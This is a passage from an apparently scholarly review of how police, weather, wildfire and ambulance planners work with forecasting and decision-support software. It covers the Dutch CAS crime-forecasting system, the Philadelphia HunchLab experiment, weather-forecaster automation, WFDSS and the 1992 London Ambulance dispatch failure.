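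These results weaken any claim that forecasting needs human intuition. The challenge to planners may be even greater than the results suggest, because the professionals had excellent conditions for developing skill. They make precise predictions, find out what happened and receive a score, while a sergeant planning patrols seldom gets such feedback. An AI system that matches the professionals could therefore be much better than the sergeant at answering Metaculus-style questions.

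Local planning involves different questions, however. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. AI systems can find extensive news coverage of such subjects. Whether two groups of football supporters will meet outside a particular pub may depend on what someone told an officer the day before, and the software cannot use that information unless someone enters it into a system. Getting people to share such information is a skill that the tournaments do not measure. A force that cut back on local contacts because its software forecasts well could make its forecasts worse.

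Planners also change what they are predicting. Forecasting Tesla's deliveries has almost no effect on them, but police sent to a place where disorder is forecast may prevent it or provoke it. The planner therefore needs to know what would happen under each possible plan, and accurate predictions of events the forecaster cannot influence are only indirect evidence of that ability. Even with a good forecast, a commander still has to decide which outcomes to prefer.

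A force could compare its own planners with an AI system fairly cheaply. Before each event, the planners and the system could separately use the same intelligence to estimate the probability of outcomes that can be checked later, such as whether attendance will exceed 5,000 or a march will leave its agreed route. Most forces would need several years of events for a firm answer, but the planners would get regular feedback in the meantime, and the force would have a baseline for their unaided performance.

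## Observation and interviews inside police forces

An accurate forecast makes no difference to policing if nobody acts on it, and staff may rewrite it before it reaches patrol officers. Comparing plans with crime records doesn't show either problem, so some researchers have watched what people inside police forces do with the software.

Lauren Waardenburg, who studies organisations, followed the Dutch police's crime-forecasting system for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. She spent 565 hours observing the intelligence staff at a police station in a large city and conducted 33 interviews with them, the system's developers, police managers and patrol officers. Her fullest account is *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021). The main finding, according to the summary of a journal version, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, is that the staff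 who were supposed to pass on the system's predictions eventually replaced them with their own judgements.

### How the Dutch system worked

The Dutch police began work on the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) in 2012 by hiring three data scientists. PredPol, an American program, inspired the design, but the police built their own version to avoid sharing sensitive data with a company. They first used CAS in one district in 2013, tested it in five large cities in 2015 and then extended it nationwide.

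CAS divided the country into squares 125 metres on each side. For each square, the data scientists took three years of records at two-week intervals, which gave 76 snapshots. Each snapshot contained 47 variables that might help predict a crime such as burglary. Nineteen described the population, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households, and 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. Each snapshot also recorded whether a crime followed within the next two weeks.

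Logistic regression, a statistical method, then found the weight for each variable that best fitted these records. To make a forecast, the program multiplies each variable by its weight, adds the results to a baseline and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−total</sup>). In an example with invented numbers, the baseline is −5, each recent burglary nearby adds 0.8 and each known burglar living nearby adds 0.5. A square with two recent burglaries and one known burglar has a total of −2.9, which gives a probability of about 5%. A square with neither has a probability of about 0.7%.

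Squares whose probability passed a set threshold appeared in colour on a map, with darker colours for higher risk. CAS also predicted which four-hour blocks would be riskiest. Staff received new maps every week.

### From messengers to curators

Police managers rarely looked at the maps. They left this to back-office staff who had until then searched police databases on request. One data scientist said these staff would print what they found, staple it and hand it to their boss. The job had low status, and one staff member described the department as a shelter for officers with bad backs or illnesses.

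When CAS arrived, the police renamed some staff intelligence officers and asked them to interpret its crime forecasts. Evaluators from the Dutch police academy recommended that these officers update each forecast for local events, such as a burglar's arrest, add useful details and explain why crime was likely in that area. The data scientists thought the officers could do all this without knowing how the model worked.

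At first the intelligence officers acted as what Waardenburg calls messengers, copying out the forecasts. A week has 42 four-hour blocks and each station received forecasts for four types of crime, so the officers had to select a time block from a menu 168 times. They typed every forecast into a document because they were afraid to leave out one that might come true. They wrongly assumed that the managers would know what the predictions were based on. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

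The intelligence officers then tried to become interpreters, which meant finding out why CAS had marked a particular square. One of them, whom Waardenburg calls Fred, said that police could patrol a square that was red because of past burglaries, but if it was red because wealthy people lived there, it might be better to advise residents to improve their locks. The intelligence officers asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each forecast, and one said that even the top three variables would help. They received only a list of all the variables in the model. The data scientists said the mathematics was so complex that it probably went beyond human reasoning.

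Waardenburg accepts that the system was opaque in practice and concludes that the intelligence officers faced a barrier they could not cross. But logistic regression is one of the easier methods to inspect. In the invented example, anyone can see that the burglaries added 1.6 to the total and the known burglar 0.5. With 47 variables, a program could still rank the contributions to each forecast. The ranking would not prove what caused the crime, especially where variables rise and fall together, but it would have given Fred much of what he wanted. The barrier may therefore have come as much from limited contact between the two departments, which met about twice a year, as from the algorithm.

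Without an explanation, the intelligence officers searched the police records themselves. They wondered why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. Victims who had been at work all day could report only that the burglary had happened between, say, 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. The intelligence officers inferred that CAS treated such burglaries as happening at the start of the period, and suggested another way to calculate the times. The data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. They also dismissed a report that CAS was predicting thefts from cars in a place where cars were not allowed.

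Noticing such problems is the kind of new skill that Zuboff expected computerised work to develop. The intelligence officers also learned what their colleagues needed by printing out forecasts and asking police officers to make sense of them. The intelligence officers cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time blocks and 56 locations to five time blocks and two locations. They removed burglary forecasts if there had been no burglaries the week before, and added details such as outdated locks or the names of possible suspects.

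Managers liked the shorter advice and gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings. The station then won a national award for cutting burglaries by 47% in a year, and its managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that burglary may have fallen for other reasons, such as criminals turning to cybercrime. Even if the patrols caused the fall, they followed forecasts that the intelligence officers had already selected and edited.

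In the last stage, the intelligence officers became curators, who chose the advice themselves. They had their local IT desk build an Excel tool that stored police reports and displayed past patterns. It made no predictions, but they could see how it reached its results. One officer, Wendy, said they would identify a problem before they looked at CAS, and would then find that "it supports our judgment". Used this way, CAS could easily feed confirmation bias, and Wendy did not describe what happened when it disagreed with them.

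The managers never noticed the change. The head of intelligence told his staff not to bother them with details of the tools behind a recommendation, and during presentations managers checked their phones when the explanations began. By the end, they received a single slide with a short piece of advice and no source. The advice on one slide was to test drivers for alcohol and drugs at certain places on weekend nights. The managers usually followed the advice.

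### Why patrol officers trusted "the algorithm"

Patrol officers were even less able than managers to tell where the advice came from. In June 2018 an intelligence officer called Louisa prepared a briefing slide about a forecast of public nuisance. She had found a possible suspect in the police databases and added him by hand. Several patrol officers objected that this man was a much more serious criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. Their commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link, and the officers accepted this.

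*Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, examines why officers gave way so readily. Many were impressed by how complicated CAS seemed. One had heard that it used so many variables that the "machine must really be a monster". Another wondered whether burglars were that predictable, but decided not to think about it too much because others understood these things better.

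The slides also hid how much their makers had chosen. The original map could show whole districts covered in hot spots, but officers saw a short, tidy list. Suspects the intelligence officers had added from other databases looked like part of the algorithm's results. CAS's lead developer had wanted the advice to sound like what police officers themselves say, and adding suspects and local details made it familiar to them.

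Following the forecasts also made patrols feel more worthwhile. One officer said he felt useless when he was just driving around and was glad to be told where a burglary was likely. He considered a neighbourhood officer's view subjective and thought the data might show a different problem.

But the intelligence officers' choices were subjective too. Once, Louisa had to choose between two hot spots that often appeared on the map and two that had never appeared before. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the same places. Their choice may have kept the patrols interested, but it had little to do with where a burglary was most likely.

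These officers showed something close to automation bias, except that the judgement they failed to check was often a colleague's. Their behaviour also seems to conflict with the survey by Selten and colleagues, in which Dutch officers trusted advice less when it contradicted their intuition. Officers at the briefing did distrust the advice, and said so, but a commander overruled them, and the online survey involved no commander. How far officers resist a doubtful recommendation may depend on whether their superiors let them, which an experiment on individuals cannot measure.

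### Who gained skill and who lost work

Before CAS, neighbourhood officers wrote their own task lists for patrols. As the force came to rely on forecasts, these lists began to look random and personal, and managers took over writing them, with intelligence officers as their main source. Planning came to depend more on knowledge of the databases than on knowledge of the streets. Much of the discretion passed to these managers and intelligence officers, rather than to the system's designers as in the agencies that Bovens and Zouridis studied.

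The change caused surprisingly little conflict. Waardenburg and colleagues contrast this with a study of a telecommunications company, where data scientists claimed they could predict customers' behaviour without the personal relationships that account managers relied on. The account managers refused to use the predictions, and the dispute ended in layoffs. At the Dutch station, the intelligence officers turned the predictions into advice that patrol officers could use, which may have prevented a similar clash.

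It is harder to say whether anyone lost skill. The neighbourhood officers lost a planning task, but nobody tested whether they had become worse at doing it unaided. They continued to work in their neighbourhoods, so they may have kept most of the knowledge the task required.

The intelligence officers learned new skills, but nobody measured how good their advice was. A researcher could compare old CAS maps and the corresponding slides with the crimes recorded in the following weeks. Meehl's work suggests that many of the officers' changes would have made the forecasts less accurate. For example, removing a burglary forecast because the previous week was quiet gives a lot of weight to a single week. But the officers also suggested what to do about crimes, and comparing forecasts would not measure any benefit from those suggestions.

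Observation was much better than interviews for discovering who made the decisions. Managers believed that CAS was guiding their choices, so interviewing only managers would have led to the wrong conclusion. Waardenburg learned otherwise because she sat beside the intelligence officers, did some of their work and taught newcomers to use CAS. Working closely with one group may have led her to see events from its point of view. Her detailed evidence comes from one station, although she also attended regional and national meetings where intelligence officers from elsewhere came to agree that they needed to replace the predictions.

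### The end of the Dutch system

CAS is no longer in use. The entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register records that the police decided to phase it out from 1 December 2025 after an evaluation. In February 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the police had dropped it quietly, and a member of parliament, El Abassi, asked the justice minister to explain.

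The minister, Van Weel, replied in March in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, writing that CAS had helped several police teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. The criteria the police had set for it no longer met current standards, and correcting its shortcomings would have taken more effort than it was worth. El Abassi had asked whether CAS had ever had clear goals and measurable criteria for success, and Van Weel answered that the results of preventive measures are generally hard to measure.

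Waardenburg's findings suggest a further difficulty in evaluating CAS. If intelligence officers elsewhere also replaced the forecasts without telling their managers, a fall in crime at their stations would be little evidence of how well CAS worked. An evaluation would have had to record which forecasts staff used, changed or ignored.

Van Weel also assured parliament that CAS had never led to police action without additional, up-to-date information and human judgement. The fieldwork did find people using their judgement, perhaps more than he meant to claim. But a person's involvement did not ensure that anyone checked the advice. The commander at the nuisance briefing did not know how Louisa had linked the suspect to the forecast, yet he used her department's authority to silence officers who knew the man.

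The shutdown of CAS in December 2025 gives researchers a chance to study how planners perform without it. At the station Waardenburg observed, the intelligence officers had already stopped relying on CAS by 2019, so losing it should have changed little. Stations that still planned patrols from the map in 2025 would have had more to relearn. If both kinds of station kept their plans, researchers could compare those made before and after the shutdown.

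### The Philadelphia experiment

In Philadelphia, officers received forecasts without an intelligence department to rewrite them. From June 2015 to January 2016, the city's police tested a program called HunchLab, which divided the city into squares 500 feet (about 150 metres) on each side. For every eight-hour shift, it selected the three squares where crime was most likely in each police district.

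The researchers randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups of five. The first phase, in summer, covered daytime property crime. They then reassigned the districts for a winter phase on violent crime, with patrols from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. The table gives the results compared with the control group, as reported by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews research on crime prevention.

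| Group | What officers did | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Patrolled as usual, without seeing the forecasts | – | – |
| Awareness | Heard the forecasts at roll call and visited the squares when they could | No significant difference | 56% higher |
| Marked car | Kept one police car for the squares | 46% lower | 24% higher |
| Unmarked car | Kept one unmarked car for the squares | No significant difference | No significant difference |

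CrimeSolutions rates the programme ineffective overall. The experiment's main paper, *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor, Askey and colleagues, 2020), is more positive about the marked cars. It reports a smaller fall in property crime, 31%, but also a 40% fall in the eight hours after the patrols. However, according to its summary, these reductions were probably too small to affect property crime across a district or the city.

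The percentages are unreliable because few crimes happened in such small areas. It is hard to see how telling officers about three squares at roll call could have raised violent crime there by more than half. Chance seems a more likely explanation, even though the difference was statistically significant. The favourable result for marked cars could also be due to chance, although research on hot spots policing makes a real effect more plausible there.

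The experiment also did not show whether HunchLab was better than officers at choosing where to patrol. The marked-car districts had both a forecast and a car reserved for acting on it, while the control districts had neither. No group sent a reserved car to places that officers had picked themselves. If such a group had reduced property crime just as much, the benefit would have come from the patrols and not from the software.

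### Officers who felt overruled

In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019) analysed notes from just over 100 randomly chosen eight-hour shifts. Eight researchers rode with officers on these shifts, in marked and unmarked cars.

Many officers thought the software ignored what they knew. One told a researcher to ask street officers where the squares should be, because "they know where crime is". Others thought the idea was hopeless because people were too strange for a computer to predict. Ratcliffe and colleagues quote a similar complaint from Sarah Brayne's research in Los Angeles, where a police captain described officers who said they had worked in an area for ten years and could have named the crime spots themselves.

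The complaint in Los Angeles was that the forecasts were obvious, while many in Philadelphia thought they were wrong. Two officers there said that HunchLab sent them to roughly the same squares three nights in a row and nothing happened. But even if a square had a 2% chance of a violent crime on each shift, which would be very high for such a small area, three nights in a row would pass without one about 94% of the time. Like the Coast Guard planners in Boston, these officers needed some knowledge of probability to judge the software fairly.

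The same two officers had a stronger case when they complained about the response to a killing one block outside a square. They expected the next patrols to move closer to it, presumably because a shooting can lead to retaliation nearby, and were annoyed when the square stayed where it was. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite research showing that retaliatory shootings happen in nearby blocks soon afterwards. HunchLab partly accounted for crimes that follow each other closely, but the officers could not see how, or correct it when it seemed to miss one.

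Some of the puzzling changes may have come from the experiment itself. Another officer complained that a square had disappeared from the map shortly before a killing there. The researchers had asked for a small random element in the forecasts so that the same squares would not appear every day. An officer who didn't know this could reasonably conclude that the software was erratic.

Officers most resented leaving colleagues to handle calls without them. Philadelphia's police received no additional cars for the experiment, and the reserved cars did not answer ordinary calls outside their squares. Officers listened to the radio while others handled fights and reports of people with guns. One pair became angrier with every call they had to leave to someone else. Officers were allowed to go when a colleague asked for help, but many did not understand this at first. A clearer briefing might have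 prevented some of the anger, but it would not have fixed the shortage of cars.

Officers did not object in this way to the ordinary crime maps their districts already used, although HunchLab used the same crime records. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that a map of past crimes leaves officers free to decide what it means and where to go. HunchLab took that decision away. If this is right, officers were defending their discretion at least as much as their knowledge, and a more accurate forecast would not have satisfied them.

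### Officers who learned new streets

Other officers learned from the forecasts. One had worked in her district for years and was surprised by how many streets she had never patrolled before she began visiting the forecast squares. Her experience casts some doubt on the claim that long-serving officers already know where all the crime is, since they learn most about the places they already visit.

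Because little happened in the squares, officers also had time to talk to people. Some said that they spoke to residents much more than usual and gathered useful information. During one shift, a researcher watched officers deal with a woman begging outside a shop and then tell a group of children playing in a dark street to go home. Automation gave the officers in these cars more everyday reasons for contact with the public, whereas Joh had feared that it would remove them.

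These officers gained local knowledge because someone sent them to unfamiliar places and relieved them of most radio calls. A supervisor could achieve the same by choosing quiet streets at random, so the forecasts would matter only if they led officers to streets more worth knowing.

Each phase lasted about three months, and the researchers did not test what officers knew before or afterwards. A simple test would be to ask officers to mark on a map where they expected burglaries in the coming month and to describe the streets they had chosen, both before the patrols began and a year after they ended.

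## Field studies of weather, wildfire and emergency planners

Weather services routinely keep the computer's forecast, the forecast a human issued and a record of the actual weather, so they can calculate whether the human improved on the computer. Police forces lack this kind of evidence. Forecasters have also spent more than half a century working with automated guidance, the computer forecasts that they can accept or amend.

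### Snellman's warning

By the 1970s, physics-based models predicted the state of the atmosphere over the United States, and a statistical program called MOS turned their output into local forecasts, such as the chance of rain. Snellman, who headed scientific services in the western region of the National Weather Service, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that forecasters could now come to work, accept the computer's figures, put them into words and go home without using their knowledge of meteorology. He called this "meteorological cancer" because the habit was slowly spreading. Forecasters had good reason to adopt it, because managers usually criticised those who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who did so and were right.

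Some managers wanted people to forecast only the first few hours and leave the rest to computers. Snellman objected that a forecaster who accepts computer guidance until a crisis is like an athlete who never practises before an important game. Bainbridge made much the same argument about industrial operators six years later.

Snellman had little evidence that forecasts had become worse. Chicago's had worsened slightly over six years and then recovered, and he admitted that this could have other causes. He noted that Chicago's forecasts had also improved after he left the office there in 1951, which did not show that his leaving was the cause.

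He had better evidence for a remedy. From December 1975, the western region compared each office's rain forecasts with MOS and sent out a weekly ranking. The ranking used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose MOS gives a 70% chance of rain and a forecaster raises it to 90%. If it rains, the forecaster's score falls from 0.09 to 0.01, but if it stays dry, it rises from 0.49 to 0.81. The change improves the score on average only if the true chance of rain is above 80%, so forecasters gain nothing by departing from the guidance without good reason.

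The forecasters' lead over MOS had been narrowing, but it widened that winter and was the largest yet for the later parts of the forecast period. Weekly scores are unlikely to have restored lost skill within a few months, so the forecasters more likely still had their skill but had stopped using it, as the Polish doctors may have done. But Snellman had no comparison group, and the ranking covered only two places in each office's area, so forecasters may have concentrated their efforts there.

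Overall scores can also hide the skill that matters most. In airport forecasts, forecasters and MOS scored about equally under the official system. But forecasters correctly predicted 28% of cases of cloud below 1,000 feet, which can disrupt flights, while MOS predicted only 11%. These percentages leave out false alarms, so they do not prove the forecasters were better overall, but they show why a service should score dangerous conditions separately.

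### How much forecasters add

*National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary*, by Cooley, Zbar and colleagues, reports that local forecasters beat the central guidance on temperature and rain between 1973 and 1978, but by a generally shrinking margin. Both sets of forecasts improved, but the guidance improved faster. This does not rule out a loss of skill. Local forecasters started from the guidance, so its improvement could have hidden a decline in what they added.

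*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) found that when forecasters at the national center predicted an inch or more of rain for the next day, their forecasts scored 20% to 40% better than two leading American models and 5% to 15% better than the main European one. Part of this lead may have come from newer observations, since the forecasters issued their forecasts three to seven hours after the models' results became available.

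Forecasters also made useful changes to temperature forecasts. When they changed the MOS figure only slightly, they reduced its error by about 5%. When they changed it by at least 8°F (4.4°C), which they seldom did, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. This is some evidence against Meehl's expectation that people who overrule a formula will mostly make it worse, perhaps because forecasters get prompt feedback that most planners lack. But forecasters could also see other models, and some of their best changes may have come from relying on a better one.

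Human forecasters' advantage disappeared against the strongest automated forecasts, which combined many model runs and corrected the models' usual errors. In 2012, they matched such a forecast on rain, but one based on the European model beat them on maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead.

Even so, the forecasters' lead over the basic European model on rain had almost doubled in five years. Novak and colleagues think the forecasters were learning when to depart from the model, helped by a policy of starting from the best guidance and changing it only when confident. They also repeat the meteorologist Lance Bosart's warning that forecasters may lose this skill as automation increases. By 2017, according to Novak's *Trends in the Evolving Role of the Forecaster*, forecasters were coming to see their role as intervening selectively and helping people use forecasts to make decisions.

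### AI models of hurricanes

In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its forecasts. These models learn patterns from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that a Google DeepMind model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly more accurately than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate from 48 to 120 hours ahead.

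In the Atlantic, forecasters predicted intensity, the strength of a storm's winds, better than every model at 12 and 96 hours ahead and about as well as DeepMind's model at other lead times. They also did better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 35 mph) in a day. But that comparison covered 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model was available for only part of the last season, so it is weak evidence on whether forecasters beat the newest AI.

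In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is better than any individual model, but the National Hurricane Center's own figures for storm paths in 2025 contradict this. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model led again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model matched the official forecast on intensity up to early September, and that an automated combination of models did better than both.

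The center also has a way to tell a difficult season from poor forecasting, which most police forces lack. It compares its errors with those of a simple baseline that uses a storm's current behaviour and the history of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

As an invented example, suppose the baseline's average error rises from 20 to 38 knots in a hard season, and the forecasters' from 12 to 18. Their errors are 50% larger, but their skill has risen from 40% to about 53%. Similarly, in the Atlantic in 2025, intensity errors were well above average but skill stayed near its record high. A police force could likewise use last year's crime counts as a baseline for its patrol plans.

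None of these scores measures how well forecasters predict without models. Official forecasters see the models' output as they work, so a good forecast may reflect their judgement, the models or both. Only predictions made before they looked at any model could show whether they are losing skill.

AI could also make it harder for forecasters to know when to overrule a model. Those that Novak and colleagues studied seem to have taken years to learn this for the European model. In Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry says developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, and that nobody knows why the models get a forecast right or wrong. A forecaster may barely have learned a model's weaknesses before a new version replaces it.

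### From forecasts to evacuation

DeepMind's model did best in the Atlantic over a period that includes the hours when officials have to warn the public. The Hurricane Center issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or a storm surge, and a warning at about 36 hours. In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. County officials in Florida who relied on the conventional models would have had less time to prepare.

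Evacuation decisions also depend on the storm's strength, and the official forecast of Isaias's intensity was better than DeepMind's. Officials need stable forecasts too, because a county cannot easily undo an evacuation order. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 the official four- and five-day path forecasts changed less between updates than those of the models they compared. Michael Brennan, the center's director, told Meszaros that this continuity is one of the main things human forecasters provide.

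An AI forecast can also change how boldly people act. Before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, DeepMind's model gave forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Four days before landfall, the official forecast showed a major hurricane crossing western Jamaica. Its track was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency. The forecasters' boldness was justified in this case, but a model that had done well all season could make them just as confident in a wrong forecast. One storm cannot show how well they would distinguish a wrong forecast from a right one.

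### The wildfire planning system

US wildfire managers must record their strategy in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS), a web program that federal agencies adopted in 2009. Policy requires them to publish a decision when a fire escapes the first crews sent to fight it or exceeds the initial response, and when they let a fire burn partly for its ecological benefits while protecting homes or other assets.

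Noble (2019), in *Exploring Adoption Success of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System*, explains how the program works. A user draws a planning area on a map, and the program fills in the existing land-management objectives and the known assets inside it, such as houses, power lines and the habitats of rare species. Staff then rate the risk to those assets, assess how large a team the fire needs, set objectives, choose a course of action and estimate its cost. For example, an objective might be to let fire play its natural role in a wilderness area, and the course of action might be to use trails and natural barriers to keep it there.

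The result is a several-page document with maps, tables and a written rationale. A senior land manager, such as a district ranger or forest supervisor, approves it. The incident commander, who directs the crews, is then supposed to carry out the strategy. WFDSS can also model where a fire may spread, but people choose the strategy.

### When the decision comes first

Noble interviewed 42 of the 106 Forest Service employees he contacted in the Pacific Northwest. Most interviewees valued the system but said they used it mainly to document decisions they had already reached by talking to colleagues. Using it usually did not change their minds. The published version of the study, *Exploring adoption of the wildland fire decision support system* (Noble and Paveglio, 2020), reports the same main finding.

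Lack of time was a major reason. When a fire is moving quickly towards houses, managers have to arrange evacuations and brief incoming teams before they can fill in a form. By the time they finish it, the wind may have shifted and the crews may be doing something else. Incident teams sometimes did not receive the written strategy, or received it and ignored it.

The system was more likely to inform a decision when a fire was remote, posed no immediate threat to anything important, or was between days of rapid growth. It therefore had the most influence when managers had time to think, and the least in the fast-moving fires that force people to evacuate. It also helped when several agencies shared responsibility. Managers described projecting the program on a screen while fire staff, biologists and others worked through it together. One said its value lay in "guiding a conversation". Some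 also used it as a checklist, and occasionally found a threatened asset or a management area they had overlooked.

Fillmore and Paveglio (2023), in *Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS)*, found a similar pattern in 46 interviews in the Southwest. Experienced managers spoke openly about "gaming" the program, adjusting its output to match their own judgement of a fire's risk or the team it needed. Others hesitated to overrule its recommendations because they feared being blamed if something went wrong. Snellman had described the same incentive among weather forecasters more than 40 years earlier.

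Fire managers treat models of fire behaviour in much the same way. In *Wildfire decision support tools*, Rapp, Rabung and colleagues (2020) concluded that managers may use these models but do not let them determine their decisions. Fillmore and Paveglio add that, in this research, managers often used the models to confirm their intuition instead of comparing alternatives. Like the Dutch intelligence officers, they risked confirmation bias.

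### What the system leaves out

Managers told Noble that experienced colleagues knew how fire behaved locally and could usually reach most of the same conclusions without the program. Managers also had to consider pressure from residents and elected officials, which often affected what crews did but did not necessarily appear in the document. The program also could not include assets that nobody had mapped. Users in the Southwest said that national data, such as property boundaries, were useful, but that local data on archaeological sites and sensitive habitats were often missing or out of date. The archaeologist or biologist in the room therefore had to know which sites or habitats were missing from the map.

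Even the published documents could contain little about a particular fire. Noble cites a 2014 internal review that found most objectives were so general that they "could apply to any fire in the country". A later reader would learn that a manager had followed the procedure, but not necessarily why the manager had chosen to stop the fire at one ridge rather than another.

These interviews contain little sign that software has eroded fire managers' judgement. The managers worried more about losing the ability to use the software, which Noble's interviewees said faded quickly, especially in forests with few fires. In the Southwest, groups relied on a shrinking number of "drivers", colleagues who could operate the program while others discussed the fire. This shift in skill leaves forests vulnerable, because even one with two good drivers may have neither available when it needs one.

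The interviews cannot show how good the decisions were. *Wildfire decision support tools*, a separate review with the same main title as Rapp and colleagues' study, notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to whether such tools improve decisions. Managers may also misjudge how much WFDSS influences them. Researchers could check this by asking managers to write down their strategy before they open the program, and comparing it with the published version and what crews did.

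Both sets of interviews also concern an older version of WFDSS. A new version became the official system in March 2025, and Wildland Fire Management RD&A's *WFDSS Next Gen Released March 2025* (2025) describes it as more intuitive and centred on the map. If the new version is quicker to use, managers may be able to consult it before they decide. But further improvement will be slow, because budget cuts reduced the development staff by 80% for the 2026 financial year, according to the system's help site, WFDSS (2025).

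### Emergency managers and language models

There is much less evidence on emergency managers who use language models to draft plans or training exercises. Surveys can record whether they fear losing the ability to plan, but this fear is not evidence that they have lost it.

The wildfire interviews suggest that a model that drafts a plan in minutes could relieve the shortage of time that leads managers to write the document after the decision. But it could also remove the reason for bringing people together, and so the conversation that many managers valued most. Researchers could test both effects in an exercise by giving some teams a drafted evacuation plan and asking others to write their own. They could then take the software away, close a main road and measure how well each team revised its plan.

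## Official inquiries into planning failures

Control rooms sometimes lose their software during real emergencies, which tests how well staff can work without it far more severely than any exercise. When a failure leads to an official inquiry, investigators can obtain logs, recordings and internal letters that researchers seldom see. Two breakdowns at London's ambulance service, in 1992 and 2017, show how staff coped when they had to take over from a machine. The third case concerns whether people checked a machine's output. In 2025, West Midlands Police gave false information, some of it from an AI tool, to the body advising on a football match.

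### How London's dispatchers lost track of the ambulances

Before the London Ambulance Service computerised, its dispatchers worked on paper. A call-taker wrote the details of each emergency on a form and found the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who looked for duplicate calls and passed it to the allocator for the north-east, north-west or south of the city. The allocator kept forms recording where each ambulance was, and chose which ambulance to send. The process was supposed to take no more than three minutes. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes this method as slow and prone to error, and everyone who gave evidence supported using technology to improve it.

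Managers wanted software that would track every vehicle and propose the nearest one available. The call-taker would accept the proposal if that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, and specialist allocators would handle only the remaining calls. The inquiry believed that no other British emergency service had attempted to automate so much. The design depended on near-perfect information about vehicles and left little room for human checking. The inquiry noted that regular attempts to "question or second guess the system" would make it work less well.

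During 1992 the service introduced the software in stages and kept staff closely involved. Printers produced a paper copy of each call, and an allocator for each of the three divisions worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher. When the software showed an ambulance in the wrong place, these staff could correct the record and send a different ambulance.

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers removed most of these safeguards. They scrapped the paper records and the boxes of vehicle forms, rearranged the room, separated the allocators from the radio operators and began running all three divisions as one. They also told staff to use only the ambulances the software proposed.

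Staff could cope with the software's mistakes while there were few calls. As the day got busier, the software lost track of more vehicles. Radio blackspots and crowded channels blocked some updates, and some crews pressed the wrong buttons or took a different ambulance from the one they had logged on to. The software then sent two ambulances to one patient, or overlooked the closest one. Each wasted journey left fewer ambulances for the next call, so the software had to search farther away and took longer to find one.

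The system also displayed a message whenever it could not account for something. Messages that nobody dealt with generated more messages, which slowed the system and pushed older ones off the top of the screen. At one point somebody cleared the whole queue to speed the system up, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

Events outside the control room made matters worse. People who had waited too long rang again, and at the worst point on 26 October callers waited an average of about ten minutes for an answer. Frustrated crews may have pressed more buttons in the wrong order, which would have made the software's information even less accurate. An instruction to minimise radio conversations freed the channels for data but removed one of the main ways of noticing that an ambulance was going to the wrong place.

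Virginia Bottomley, the health secretary, at first told Parliament that too many calls had caused the trouble. She withdrew this explanation in February 1993, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of debates. The service had carried fewer patients on each of the two days than on an average day that month. The inquiry also found that the software worked the same way before and during the breakdown. The main change was that staff could no longer easily correct it.

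This is strong evidence that people had been keeping a flawed system working for months. It doesn't show which part of their work mattered most, because managers changed so much on a single morning. For example, it is unclear whether losing the paper did more damage than separating colleagues who were used to solving problems together.

The London Ambulance Service's dispatch failure in 1992 is not evidence of deskilling, because the allocators had been choosing ambulances themselves until that morning. They lost track of where the vehicles were, much as Bainbridge warned that plant operators could lose track of a process within a single shift. The "skills decay" that the inquiry found was in using the new software. Much of the training took place well before the planned launch in January 1992, and staff had forgotten some of it by the time they needed it.

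### Going back to paper

On the afternoon of 27 October, the control room returned to its earlier, partly manual method. Call-takers still used the computer to record calls and find addresses, but they printed the details, and staff chose an ambulance by contacting the station nearest the patient. With extra call-takers on each shift, this worked reasonably well for a week.

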